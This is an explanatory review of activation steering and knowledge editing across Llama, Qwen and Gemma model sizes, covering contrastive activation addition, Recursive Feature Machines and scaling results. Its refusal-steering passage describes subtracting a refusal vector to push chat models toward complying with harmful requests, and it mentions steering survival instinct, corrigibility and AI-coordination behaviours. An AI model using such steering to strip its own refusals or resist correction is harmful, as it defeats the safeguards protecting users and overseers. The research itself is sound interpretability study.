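# How well steering and knowledge editing work as language models get larger

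## How steering and editing work, and what could change with size

Steering and knowledge editing are two ways to change a language model's behavior after training. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers (usually billions of them) set during training. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a vector to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each prediction. Knowledge editing usually changes a small share of the weights to replace one stored fact. Both methods take far less computation than retraining.

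Researchers have developed and tested these methods largely on small models. Most of the studies in the evidence table of *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The models people rely on are often much larger, so it matters how well the methods work as scale, the number of parameters, increases.

### Layers and the residual stream

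Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. A last step converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

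Layers pass information to each other through the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. Whatever is added stays there for every later layer, unless one of them cancels it. Steering can be simple because a vector that a researcher adds to the stream reaches later layers in the same way as a layer's own output.

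The width of the stream is the number of entries in that vector, which ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Both dimensions of most weight matrices in a layer grow with the width, so the parameters in a layer grow roughly with the width squared, and the total grows with the number of layers times the width squared. Designers usually increase both width and depth, because a model enlarged only in width would have few successive steps in which to build on earlier results, and one enlarged only in depth would have to pass everything through a narrow stream. In Meta's Llama 3 family, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8B model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the 70B model has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, and the 405B model has 126 layers and a width of 16,384.

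The increases in depth and width could both affect steering. A vector added two-fifths of the way through the layers passes through about 19 more layers in the 8B model and about 76 more in the 405B model. The wider stream also has more room to represent different concepts separately.

### Concepts as directions

Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space. Moving an activation along that direction should then make the concept stronger or weaker. The idea goes back to word vectors, where the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was roughly equal to the difference between those for "man" and "woman".

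The strong form of the hypothesis, that every concept is a direction, is almost certainly false. Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some transformers arrange in a circle. The weak form, that some concepts are directions, has a lot of support but is hard to refute, because any concept that fails can be excluded from the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to name the model, the place in the model, the concept and the dataset. Finding a clean direction for sentiment in a 7B model, for example, does not guarantee that the 70B model of the same family has one, so researchers have to check each size separately.

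Concept directions may interfere with each other less in larger models because those models are wider. Models seem to hold more concepts than the residual stream has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The directions therefore cannot all be at right angles, and a push along one also moves others slightly. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, which is 0.016 at a width of 4,096 and 0.008 at 16,384, so a wider model should have less interference if the number of concepts is fixed. But a larger model probably stores more concepts too, so width alone doesn't show whether interference falls with size. Braun (2025) notes in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that growth in capacity and in the number of concepts can encourage features to share a direction or to spread over curved surfaces.

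### Contrastive activation addition, step by step

Steering requires a direction, which contrastive activation addition (CAA) gets from paired examples. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced the method in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). They start with a question that has two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour of interest. One question is whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang, with option A for yes and option B for no. They make two copies of the question, each ending in a different answer letter, and run both through the model. For each copy, they record the residual stream at a chosen layer, at the position of the answer letter. Then they subtract one record from the other.

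Since the two texts differ only in the last letter, most of what they share cancels. What is left mixes the behaviour with the plain difference between "A" and "B". The letter difference averages out over many questions, provided that each letter stands for the behaviour about equally often. The steering vector is the mean over all N pairs:

v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Here aᵢ⁺ is the activation for the copy of question i that shows the behaviour, and aᵢ⁻ is the activation for its opposite. When the model later writes an answer, the researchers add the vector at the same layer, at every token position after the user's prompt:

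h′ = h + αv

The vector h is the residual stream before the change, h′ is the stream after it, and α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour. The layer and the strength together are the operating point, which researchers normally find by trying different layers and keeping the one with the largest effect.

For example, suppose the stream has only two dimensions. The first pair gives activations of (3, 1) with the behaviour and (1, 2) without it, a difference of (2, −1). The second pair gives (4, 3) and (2, 0), a difference of (2, 3). The average difference is v = (2, 1). If a new prompt produces h = (1, 1), steering with α = 1.5 moves it to (1, 1) + (3, 1.5) = (4, 2.5), and steering with α = −1 moves it to (−1, 0).

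The two pairs agree in the first coordinate but not in the second, where their values of −1 and 3 average to 1, which matches neither. When Braun steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of questions, behaviours whose pairs pointed in more similar directions responded more reliably to steering.

If α is too small, steering has no visible effect, and if it is too large, the output becomes gibberish. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved for a simplified model that as α grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls, with tokens outside the target concept peaking earlier than tokens inside it. Experiments on eleven language models supported this pattern. So when two models are compared at the same α, these probabilities may still be rising in one and already falling in the other. The same α also makes a different relative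 change to activations of different lengths.

### Reading a property and controlling it

Much of the evidence on size concerns reading information from a model's activations, not steering the model. Researchers usually do this reading with a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression fitted to the activations to predict some property of the text. The probe multiplies the activations by a list of weights and adds a constant to produce a score. Low accuracy can mean that the researcher looked for the wrong property. Lee and colleagues cite a small transformer trained on records of Othello games. Probes for black and white stones reached 62 to 75% accuracy, but probes for the current player's stones and the opponent's reached 99%.

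A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without needing labels for the concepts. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called SAE features, from a large dictionary. Many features match concepts that people can name. Researchers can steer the model by "clamping" a feature, which means holding its value at a chosen level. In the best-known example, researchers raised the value of a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's answers shifted towards the topic of the bridge.

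Finding information with a probe does not mean that changing it will have much effect on the output, because later layers may not use it. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish between forming a representation and using it, and only an intervention can show that the model uses it.

Geometry can also make the best direction for reading a concept a poor one for steering, even when the model does use the information. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with the concepts "cat" and "happy", whose directions are not at right angles. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to the stream and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8). A probe that reads "cat" without interference must give zero for "happy", as the weights (1, −0.75) do. The matching probe for "happy" has weights (0, 1.25). If a researcher steers by adding (1, −0.75) to the stream, the reading for "cat" rises, but the reading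 for "happy" falls by 0.94. Adding (1, 0) instead raises the reading for "cat" by one and leaves the reading for "happy" unchanged.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make the point more generally in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Stretching the coordinates of activation space also stretches a steering vector, but probe weights have to shrink to keep giving the same readings. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, but they are different kinds of object, so comparing them requires choosing how to measure angles.

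Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found a way of measuring angles that, under certain assumptions, connects the directions used for probing with those used for steering. Their theory covers the final layer, but steering tends to work best in the middle layers. They also point out that a probe can learn correlations in its training examples. For example, if the French texts were mostly about men, a probe for French could also pick up gender.

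### Knowledge editing

A knowledge edit is meant to change one fact. Suppose a researcher wants a model to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome". The usual methods calculate a small change to the weights of one or a few layers, so the researcher doesn't need to add a vector when the model runs. Researchers then test the edit in three ways. They give the model the edited prompt and check for the new answer; the share of edits that pass is the edit efficacy. They rephrase the prompt to check whether the new answer depends on the exact wording. They also ask about unrelated facts, such as the location of the Louvre, which should still be Paris. An edit can pass the first test and fail the other two.

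### Two predictions about larger models

According to the cleaner-directions prediction, a larger model has more room and more general concepts, so each concept lies closer to a single direction and is easier to steer without disturbing the rest. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) suggested a similar explanation for why Llama 3 70B withstood strong steering better than the 8B model.

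The redundancy prediction is that a larger model has more components or directions that can each support the same behaviour, so if one is changed, the others can still produce it. In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that steering had weaker effects in larger models. They suspected a related cause, that the additional computation after the steering layer "drowns out" the vector.

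They did not test this, and drowning out is not quite the same as redundancy. A vector could be drowned out merely because later layers add so much to the stream that its share shrinks, even if no other part of the model supports the old behaviour. Depth alone may not be enough to cause this, because the stream's contents persist by default. However, Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads remove what earlier layers wrote.

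The two predictions differ on a number of things that researchers can measure:

| Measurement | In larger models, if directions are cleaner | In larger models, if behaviour is redundant |
|---|---|---|
| Largest shift at each model's best operating point | As large or larger | Smaller |
| Agreement among the paired differences | Higher | No clear change |
| Removing one direction | Behaviour disappears | Behaviour survives |
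| Changing several directions or layers at once | Little gain over changing one | Large gain over changing one |
| The rest of the answer after a push | Stays changed | Drifts back |
| Rephrasing an edited fact | New answer holds | Old answer often returns |

A smaller shift is weak evidence for redundancy because it has simpler explanations. For example, a model that already refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests can gain at most five percentage points from steering towards refusal, whatever its internal structure. Experiments that remove a direction, or change several at once, test redundancy much more directly. The predictions can also both be true, since a large model might support refusal through several directions, all of them clean. It is also possible that size matters little and that most of the variation is between behaviours.

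### Four questions that studies often merge

"Does steering work better in larger models?" can mean at least four things. Two of these are whether a direction can be read, measured by probe accuracy, and how far behaviour moves, called steerability. Studies measure steerability in different ways. Some use the change in the share of answers that match the behaviour, some use the change in the probability of an answer, and some use a rating by another model. Numbers on these scales can't be compared directly.

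The average effect of steering can hide how much it varies across inputs. Suppose steering moves every answer in one model by 10 points. In another, it moves half the answers by 40 points and the other half by 20 points the wrong way. The average is 10 points in both, but steering reliably controls only the first model. Steering backfires on some inputs often enough that Braun's thesis tries to explain why.

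Interventions can also damage other aspects of a model's performance. Panickssery and colleagues checked for this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, while other researchers rate the coherence of the model's text. Studies should report damage alongside steerability, because a model that can withstand stronger steering may end up changing its behavior more, even if it responds less to each unit of strength.

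### Why size is hard to isolate

Published models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too, most plainly in their training data. For Google's Gemma 3 family, the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 2 trillion training tokens for the 1B model, 4 trillion for the 4B, 12 trillion for the 12B and 14 trillion for the 27B. The largest model thus had seven times as much text as the smallest, but only about a quarter as much per parameter. Lee and colleagues describe work on two models of 6 to 7 billion parameters in which facts took a linear form when their two parts often appeared together in the training text, as countries and capitals do, but not when they rarely did, as with companies and their chief executives. If frequency is the cause, a larger Gemma model could have cleaner directions because of its data rather than its size.

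Post-training, the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, can also differ between model sizes. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the flagship models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family go through four stages of post-training, while the smaller ones are trained to imitate the larger ones, which takes a tenth of the computing time. Meta likewise used its 405B model to improve the smaller Llama 3 models. Behaviours such as refusal depend heavily on post-training, so a gap between a small and a large Qwen3 model may come from how they were trained rather than from their size. Imitation may also make models of different sizes look more alike than they otherwise would.

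Comparing models from different generations makes it even harder to isolate the effect of size. Meta's Llama Team trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 1.8 trillion for Llama 2. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 70B differ in training data and post-training as well as size.

The cleanest public comparison across model sizes comes from the suite in *Pythia* (2023), whose models share one architecture and were trained on the same data in the same order. However, the largest has 12 billion parameters, and none went through the post-training that produces a chat assistant, so they are of little use for studying refusal. Depth and width also tend to increase together within the suite, so even a steady trend across it would not show whether the additional later layers or the wider residual stream caused it.

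## Multiple-choice steering in Llama 2 and Llama 3

The first evidence on size came from Meta's Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Ali and colleagues later added the 70B model and found that steering lost most of its effect. Hao and colleagues then compared two Llama 3 models and found the same peak effect in both. All three groups used CAA on questions with two possible answers, so their results should be easier to reconcile than most. Differences in steering strength may explain much of the disagreement.

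### Llama 2 at 7B and 13B

Panickssery and colleagues wanted to know whether CAA worked at all, not how its effect changed with model size. They steered seven behaviours, including corrigibility (accepting changes from humans), sycophancy (agreeing with the user whatever the facts), myopic reward (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later) and AI coordination (siding with other AI systems). For each behaviour, they built a vector from 290 to 1,000 questions and tested it on 50 others.

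They tried steering at each layer separately, at strengths of −1 and +1. Steering worked best around layer 13 of 32 in the 7B model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13B model. They concluded that CAA could steer all seven behaviours in both models.

Their scores also allow a rough comparison of the two sizes. Each score below is the average probability the model gave to the answer matching the behaviour, with steering at layer 13. The swing is the score at +1 minus the score at −1.

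| Behaviour | 7B at −1, 0, +1 | 13B at −1, 0, +1 | 7B swing | 13B swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.15, 0.30, 0.75 | 0.20, 0.22, 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20, 0.64, 0.91 | 0.45, 0.57, 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Hallucination | 0.39, 0.81, 0.90 | 0.42, 0.54, 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Myopic reward | 0.40, 0.75, 0.73 | 0.44, 0.49, 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Survival instinct | 0.27, 0.34, 0.62 | 0.28, 0.35, 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
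| Sycophancy | 0.54, 0.69, 0.62 | 0.56, 0.63, 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Refusal | 0.42, 0.74, 0.89 | 0.56, 0.78, 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

The average swing is 0.44 in the 7B model and 0.26 in the 13B model. The swing was smaller in the 13B model for six of the seven behaviours and the same in both models for survival instinct. It varied more between behaviours than between the two models, ranging in the 7B model from 0.08 for sycophancy to 0.71 for corrigibility. Adding the sycophancy vector made both models slightly less sycophantic on these questions.

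The comparison has weaknesses. The 7B scores come from an experiment on fine-tuning and the 13B scores from one on system prompts (standing instructions to the model), so other settings may have differed. Layer 13 was also a layer or two away from the best one in the 13B model. Most importantly, the steering strength was the same in both models. Panickssery and colleagues noted that residual stream vectors usually get longer from layer to layer and that they had not searched for the best strength at each layer. Vector lengths may also differ between models, so the same strength could have a different effect in each.

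Turner, a co-author of the CAA paper, reported in the blog post *Steering Llama 2 with contrastive activation additions* that when the models wrote free text, the hallucination vector seemed very helpful in the 7B model but had "very confusing results" in the 13B model. Turner did not know whether the analysis was wrong or the vector simply failed in the larger model. On multiple-choice questions, the same behaviour moved from 0.42 to 0.78 in the 13B model, so any failure was not general.

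### Refusal at 7B, 13B and 70B

Ali and colleagues tested how model size affects steering in the 7B, 13B and 70B Llama 2 chat models, using one behaviour, refusal. A typical question is a request for help stealing money, followed by two answers, one that declines and one that promises tips. They computed a steering vector for every layer, rescaled it to the average length of such vectors, and added or subtracted it at one layer at a time. They then measured how much the model's preference for the refusing answer changed.

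In all three models, steering worked best about 40% of the way through the layers. Subtracting the refusal vector, to push a model towards compliance, had a larger effect than adding it. Ali and colleagues attributed this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage of training that rewards a chat model for answers people prefer. That training has already pushed the model towards refusal, so steering can move it further towards compliance than towards more refusal. The Llama 2 scores in the table fit this explanation. For the 7B model, subtracting the vector lowered the score by 0.32, while adding it raised the score by 0.15.

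The peak effect fell with size, and Ali and colleagues summarised the decline with a curve:

y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

Here x is the number of parameters in billions and y is the peak effect. The curve gives these values at the three sizes:

- At 7B, e^(−2.94) is about 0.053, so y is 0.081 + 0.127, or about 0.21.
- At 13B, e^(−5.46) is about 0.004, so y is 0.081 + 0.010, or about 0.09.
- At 70B, the exponential term is practically zero, so y is about 0.08.

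The researchers fitted the formula's three free parameters (0.081, 2.4 and 0.42) to only three model sizes. A curve of this shape can pass exactly through any three points that fall steeply at first and then level off, so the fit doesn't test whether the change follows a scaling law. For models with fewer than about 2.3 billion parameters, the formula gives a change in probability greater than 1, which is impossible.

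The curve falls by 0.12 from 7B to 13B but by only 0.01 from 13B to 70B, although the second increase in model size is much larger. The evidence for a decline therefore comes mainly from the difference between two models. Panickssery and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction. Their swing for refusal at 13B was 64% of the swing at 7B, whereas the curve's value at 13B is 44% of its value at 7B.

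The experiment also covers only one behaviour, a serious limit given how much the seven behaviours in the earlier study differed. If Ali and colleagues had chosen survival instinct, they might have found no decline between 7B and 13B.

They also noticed that the best layer for adding the vector and the best layer for subtracting it were two layers apart at 7B, one apart at 13B and the same at 70B. They suggested that larger models might allow more precise steering. But neighbouring layers often work almost equally well, so a gap of one or two layers could easily be due to chance.

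### Testing whether later layers drown out the vector

Ali and colleagues suggested that a larger model might weaken the vector's effect, just as a single thought matters less in a longer train of thinking. Their results poorly fit the simplest version of this idea, in which each later layer weakens the vector. With steering at 40% of the depth, about 19 layers follow in the 7B model, 24 in the 13B model and 48 in the 70B model. The largest drop should therefore come between 13B and 70B, where the number of later layers doubles, but the effect barely changed there.

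A direct test would follow the vector through the model. The theory developed by Taimeskhanov and colleagues shows what to look for. They write the final state of the stream, before its last rescaling, as

h + αv + R(α)

where h + αv is the steered stream, as before, and R(α) is everything the later layers contribute. The vector stays in the sum, so later layers can weaken its effect either by dilution, which shrinks its share of the total, or by correction, which adds something that points against v.

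To tell these apart, researchers could run the same prompt with and without steering and subtract one stream from the other at every later layer. Suppose the added vector has a length of 20 where the stream has a length of 100. If the stream grows to 500 by the last layer and the difference along v is still 20, dilution has reduced its share from 20% to 4%. If the difference along v has shrunk to 5, later layers have corrected most of the steering. Either process could explain the results of Ali and colleagues only if it were much stronger at 13B than at 7B, and about equally strong at 13B and 70B.

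*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) made similar measurements in diffusion language models, which produce text by refining a noisy draft over many steps. The study steered the model's internal estimate of its progress at layer 6 and used probes to read that estimate at each later layer. By the final layers, the readings were almost the same as without steering, so the model had corrected most of the change. Steering towards extreme values, however, left a lasting difference. The same procedure could work in Llama 2, although these results do not show whether larger models correct more.

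However, tracking only the original direction could be misleading, because later layers may transform the added vector. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors at different layers to improve reasoning, then tested whether a vector added early turned into the vector that worked at a later layer. It concluded that early vectors did not simply turn into later ones, and that steering at different layers relied on different mechanisms. A vector's component along its original direction could therefore disappear while its full effect on the answer remained. A good test would measure the whole difference between the steered and unsteered streams, as well as the change in the answer.

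Ali and colleagues proposed two follow-up experiments, making the vector longer and adding it at several layers. If adding it at several layers restored the effect in the 70B model, the result would fit both drowning out and redundancy, since the extra additions might reach other parts of the model that support refusal. The experiment could separate the two explanations only if it were combined with measurements of the stream.

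Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that R(α) stays bounded however large α becomes, because each layer rescales its input before using it. A strong enough push must outweigh everything the later layers add. The model then ignores the prompt and its output is useless, though weaker pushes may still work. So if the push is only being drowned out, a larger model should need a stronger one, but this doesn't tell us whether it can be steered as far.

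### The stretched curve in Llama 3

Hao and colleagues varied the steering strength and got different results. They compared the 8B and 70B instruction-tuned Llama 3 models on personality traits, political bias and safety-related behaviours such as seeking power, using questions from a large set that Anthropic had generated with language models. They first found the best layer to steer in each model, which was layer 15 of 32 in the 8B model and layer 29 of 80 in the 70B model. They then tried strengths from −10 to +10 and counted how many more answers matched the behaviour with steering than without it.

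In the 8B model, positive steering increased matching answers at strengths between 0 and +2. Above +2, the model began to break down and matching answers fell below the unsteered level. In the 70B model, the useful range was 0 to +6. Hao and colleagues described the 70B curve as a horizontally scaled version of the 8B curve, with the same peak reached at a higher strength.

A simple made-up curve shows how much this matters. Suppose steering at strength α adds 20α(2 − α) percentage points of matching answers in the small model. The gain peaks at 20 points at a strength of 1 and returns to zero at 2. Stretch the curve sideways by a factor of three for the large model, so that it peaks at a strength of 3 and returns to zero at 6:

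| Steering strength | Gain in the small model | Gain in the large model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 points | 6 points |
| 1 | 20 points | 11 points |
| 2 | 0 points | 18 points |
| 3 | below 0 | 20 points |

Each model gains 20 points at its best strength, but a researcher who tested both at the same single strength could wrongly conclude that they differ in how steerable they are. At a strength of 0.5, the large model would seem less than half as steerable as the small one, while at 2, only the large model would seem steerable at all. With a tenfold stretch, the large model would gain only 2 points at a strength of 0.5, which a test with 50 questions could easily miss.

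This could account for much of what Ali and colleagues found, since they compared their models at a single steering strength. On their curve, the effect at 70B is 39% of the effect at 7B, close to the 41% in the first row of the example. The match is weak evidence, because the example is invented and the two groups studied different model families. The explanation also fits the 13B result poorly, since it would require almost all of the stretch to occur between 7B and 13B and almost none between 13B and 70B.

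A likely reason for the stretch is that the same steering strength can produce a larger relative push in one model than in another. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore reports the length of the added vector relative to the typical length of the residual stream. Hao and colleagues did not make this correction and left the best ratio between the two lengths to future work. Their result does not show whether the 70B model is harder to steer or received a smaller relative push at each strength.

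The equal peaks are better evidence about the effect of model size than the results at a fixed strength, but they come from only two models. Hao and colleagues averaged the curves over all behaviours, and the peaks varied between behaviours with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points in each model. Some behaviours could therefore have become easier to steer and others harder, even though the peaks of the averaged curves were equal. Hao and colleagues also chose the best layers at strengths of −1 and +1, which is half of the 8B model's useful range but only a sixth of the 70B model's. A different layer might have done better in the 70B model at full strength.

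### Whether larger models suffer less damage

Hao and colleagues concluded that steering does less damage to larger models' other abilities. Their main evidence is coherence, measured by having Llama 3 70B rate the grammar and sense of the steered models' answers. The ratings fell much faster for the 8B model as steering strength increased.

The stretched curve makes this result hard to interpret. If a given strength is a smaller relative push in the 70B model, it should do less damage there even if the model is no more robust. A fairer comparison would measure the damage at strengths that change each model's behaviour by the same amount. The judge is also a concern, because Llama 3 70B rated text from a steered copy of itself as well as from the 8B model. Hao and colleagues did not check its ratings against human ones.

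Their results on the MMLU exam suggest the opposite. They steered both models at a strength of +2, using vectors built from different numbers of examples, and recorded the change in score relative to the unsteered model. A negative value appears to mean a loss, since they call 89 examples best for the 8B model and 55 best for the 70B model, and those produced the highest values for each model.

| Examples used to build the vector | Change at 8B | Change at 70B |
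|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.7% | −60.0% |
| 3 | −4.8% | −17.3% |
| 13 | +3.6% | −9.3% |
| 55 | +3.2% | −7.4% |
| 89 | +3.7% | −8.4% |

The 70B model did worse at all ten sample sizes tested, including the five not shown here. Judging by the stretched curve, we would expect the opposite, because +2 is at the end of the 8B model's useful range but only a third of the way through the 70B model's. One possible reason is that the larger model can answer more questions correctly without steering, so it has more correct answers to lose. Another is that steering changes which answer letter a model tends to pick, regardless of its knowledge of the subject. The 8B model's small gains are weak evidence of an effect like this, since a vector for a personality trait is unlikely to teach a model any history or chemistry. All ten results use the same test questions, so they are not independent, but they are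 enough to reject a general claim that steering damages larger models less.

A stable MMLU score would not rule out harm to other abilities either. Raj steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and kept only steering strengths that appeared to lower scores by at most 3 percentage points on MMLU and two similar exams. The same steering lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 10 points on average. That test used only 64 questions, and only 14 of the 56 results showed a clear loss individually, but the average suggests that steering can harm multi-step reasoning even when multiple-choice scores change little.

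### Questions unlike those used to build the vector

The equal peaks in Llama 3 also depend on the test questions resembling those used to compute the vector. To test whether steering carried over to different questions, Hao and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek R1, write 540 new ones on nine behaviours. Half asked for a choice between two options in ordinary language, and half were open-ended, such as whether leaders should centralise decisions in a crisis. Llama 3 70B then rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour.

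Steering made no obvious difference at either model size. The ratings rose slightly as the steering strength increased from −2 to +2, which Hao and colleagues called a possible faint signal. The 70B model could match the 8B model on familiar questions, but its larger size did not make the vectors work reliably on new ones.

One result does hint at better generalisation in the larger model. Hao and colleagues also built vectors from a single pair of descriptions, such as one sentence about maximising control and another about deferring to humans, and tested them on the original multiple-choice questions, which look quite different. The vectors did poorly in the 8B model, but in the 70B model positive steering at least moved the answers in the intended direction. This fits the cleaner-directions prediction, although a single comparison between two models is weak evidence for it.

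The choice of score can also make steering seem to work less well in larger models. *Adaptive Activation Steering* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), for example, steered first-generation Llama models towards truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It reported that steering did not scale well beyond 7B, because larger models more often replied "I have no comments", which is truthful but uninformative.

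Putting example answers in the prompt reduced the problem. With these examples, steering raised the share of truthful answers by 11.0 percentage points at 7B and 14.2 points at 65B. The score for answers that were both truthful and informative rose by 7.1 points at 7B, 2.6 at 13B, 6.8 at 33B and 1.6 at 65B. Much of the largest model's gain in truthfulness came from uninformative answers.

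## Opposite results when models write free text

A multiple-choice test records which of two answers a model prefers, but people mostly use language models to write text. Two groups have compared model sizes on written answers, with conflicting results. Daniel Beaglehole, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues concluded that newer and larger models are more steerable, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, an account of their 2026 paper in *Science*. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, got better results from a 7B model than from a 32B model of the same family. Both groups steered all or nearly all layers and found steering vectors with an algorithm called the Recursive Feature Machine, so those choices probably don't explain the conflict.

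### A test with 512 concepts

Beaglehole and colleagues steered models towards 512 concepts in five classes of roughly 100 each. Neuroscience News gives examples from four of them: fears (of marriage, insects or buttons), experts (a medievalist), moods (boastful) and places a person might love (Boston or Kuala Lumpur). The fifth class is personas, such as Aristotle.

Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, reused the concepts and scoring from the original study, which Radhakrishnan had also worked on. Each class has five questions, which the steered model answers in at most 20 words. For example, a model steered towards a fear of bacteria is asked to name the scariest thing in the world. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judges whether the answer fits the concept. The researchers try several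 steering strengths and count the question as a success if the answer passes at any of them. A concept's score is the share of its five questions that succeed, and the published percentages are averages of these scores.

Trying several steering strengths makes the comparison between model sizes fairer in one way. Each model gets its own range, from a strength that barely changes the answer to one that makes it incoherent, so a larger model isn't penalized for needing stronger steering. But this also gives each model several chances to pass by luck. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of passing at each of six strengths, independently. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%, while a user who had to pick one strength in advance would succeed only 30% of the time. Answers at neighbouring strengths resemble each other, so the real inflation is probably smaller. The score also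 has no separate penalty for clumsy or repetitive text.

### How a Recursive Feature Machine finds a direction

The training examples come from 400 short statements, such as "Truth is objective". The researchers ask the model for its thoughts on each one, and for half of them they first add an instruction, such as to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. They record the activations at every layer, at one token near the end of the prompt, and label them 1 if the prompt had the instruction and 0 if not.

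CAA would subtract one group's average activation from the other's. A Recursive Feature Machine instead learns a curved function f that predicts the label from the activation, and finds the direction along which f changes most. It works separately on each layer:

1. Fit f by kernel regression, which predicts the label of an activation from the labels of nearby ones. At first, every direction counts equally towards distance.
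2. At each training activation xᵢ, calculate the gradient ∇f(xᵢ), a vector pointing the way the prediction rises fastest.
3. Multiply each gradient by its own transpose, which gives a matrix, and average the matrices over all n examples: M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.
4. Measure the distance between two activations x and z as √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)), so that directions that matter for the label count for more. Fit f again with these distances, and repeat for several rounds.
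5. Take the top eigenvector of the final M, the direction along which the gradients are strongest overall.

Suppose again that the stream has only two dimensions, and the gradients at two activations are (2, 1) and (2, −1). The first gives a matrix with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), and the second gives a matrix with rows (4, −2) and (−2, 1). Their average has rows (4, 0) and (0, 1), and its top eigenvector is (1, 0). In the next round, a gap of 1 in the first coordinate counts as a distance of 2, while a gap of 1 in the second still counts as 1. A gradient and its negative produce the same matrix, so M does not determine which way along the line to steer. The researchers choose the sign that correlates with the labels.

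The finished vectors have length 1, and the researchers add one at every layer except the first. With the original labels, they used strengths of 0.55 to 0.80 at 31 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.40 to 0.45 at 79 layers of the 70B models. If all the vectors in a model pointed the same way and later layers did not change them, they would add up to a length of 17 to 25 in the 8B model and 32 to 36 in the 70B models. A lower strength per layer can therefore produce a larger total change, and neither model size's strengths are comparable with those of single-layer CAA.

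### Separating size from model generation

A newer, larger model might be easier to steer because of its size or because of changes in its training. Davarmanesh and colleagues partly separated these two explanations by steering Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B. They also varied how they extracted the vectors, and the ranking of the models depended on the extraction method.

One change was to the token at which activations are recorded. All the Llama prompts end with the same four tokens: a marker that opens the heading of the model's turn, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the heading, and a line break. Beaglehole and colleagues always used the closing marker, with which the 8B model scored 49.3% on average but only 10.3% on fears. Recording at the opening marker instead raised the score on fears to 74.5% but lowered the score on moods from 99.0% to 72.5%. For each layer,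 Davarmanesh and colleagues used whichever of the four tokens attended most strongly to the instruction, and the average rose to 78.2%.

The Recursive Feature Machine made much less difference. A plain difference between the two groups' averages scored 42.1% with the closing marker and 74.4% with the attention-based choice. So most of the 8B model's low scores came from where the researchers looked for the directions, and a test that used only the closing marker would have badly underrated the model.

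The other change was to the labels. A "hard" label of 1 assumes that the instruction affects every prompt equally. But an instruction to fear snakes should affect an answer about the model's greatest fear more than one about the colour of the sky. "Soft" labels replace the 1 with the amount of attention that the chosen token pays to the instruction. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Concepts | 3.1 8B, hard | 3.1 70B, hard | 3.3 70B, hard | 3.1 8B, soft | 3.1 70B, soft | 3.3 70B, soft |
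|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 72.7 | 56.6 | 60.6 | 91.5 | 51.7 | 70.5 |
| Places | 77.9 | 88.8 | 89.4 | 95.6 | 81.7 | 93.7 |
| Personas | 62.7 | 90.1 | 79.0 | 93.6 | 76.3 | 87.6 |
| Experts | 78.6 | 87.5 | 63.5 | 96.5 | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| Moods | 99.0 | 91.8 | 81.2 | 96.9 | 82.9 | 92.2 |
| Average | 78.2 | 83.0 | 74.7 | 94.8 | 72.5 | 83.0 |

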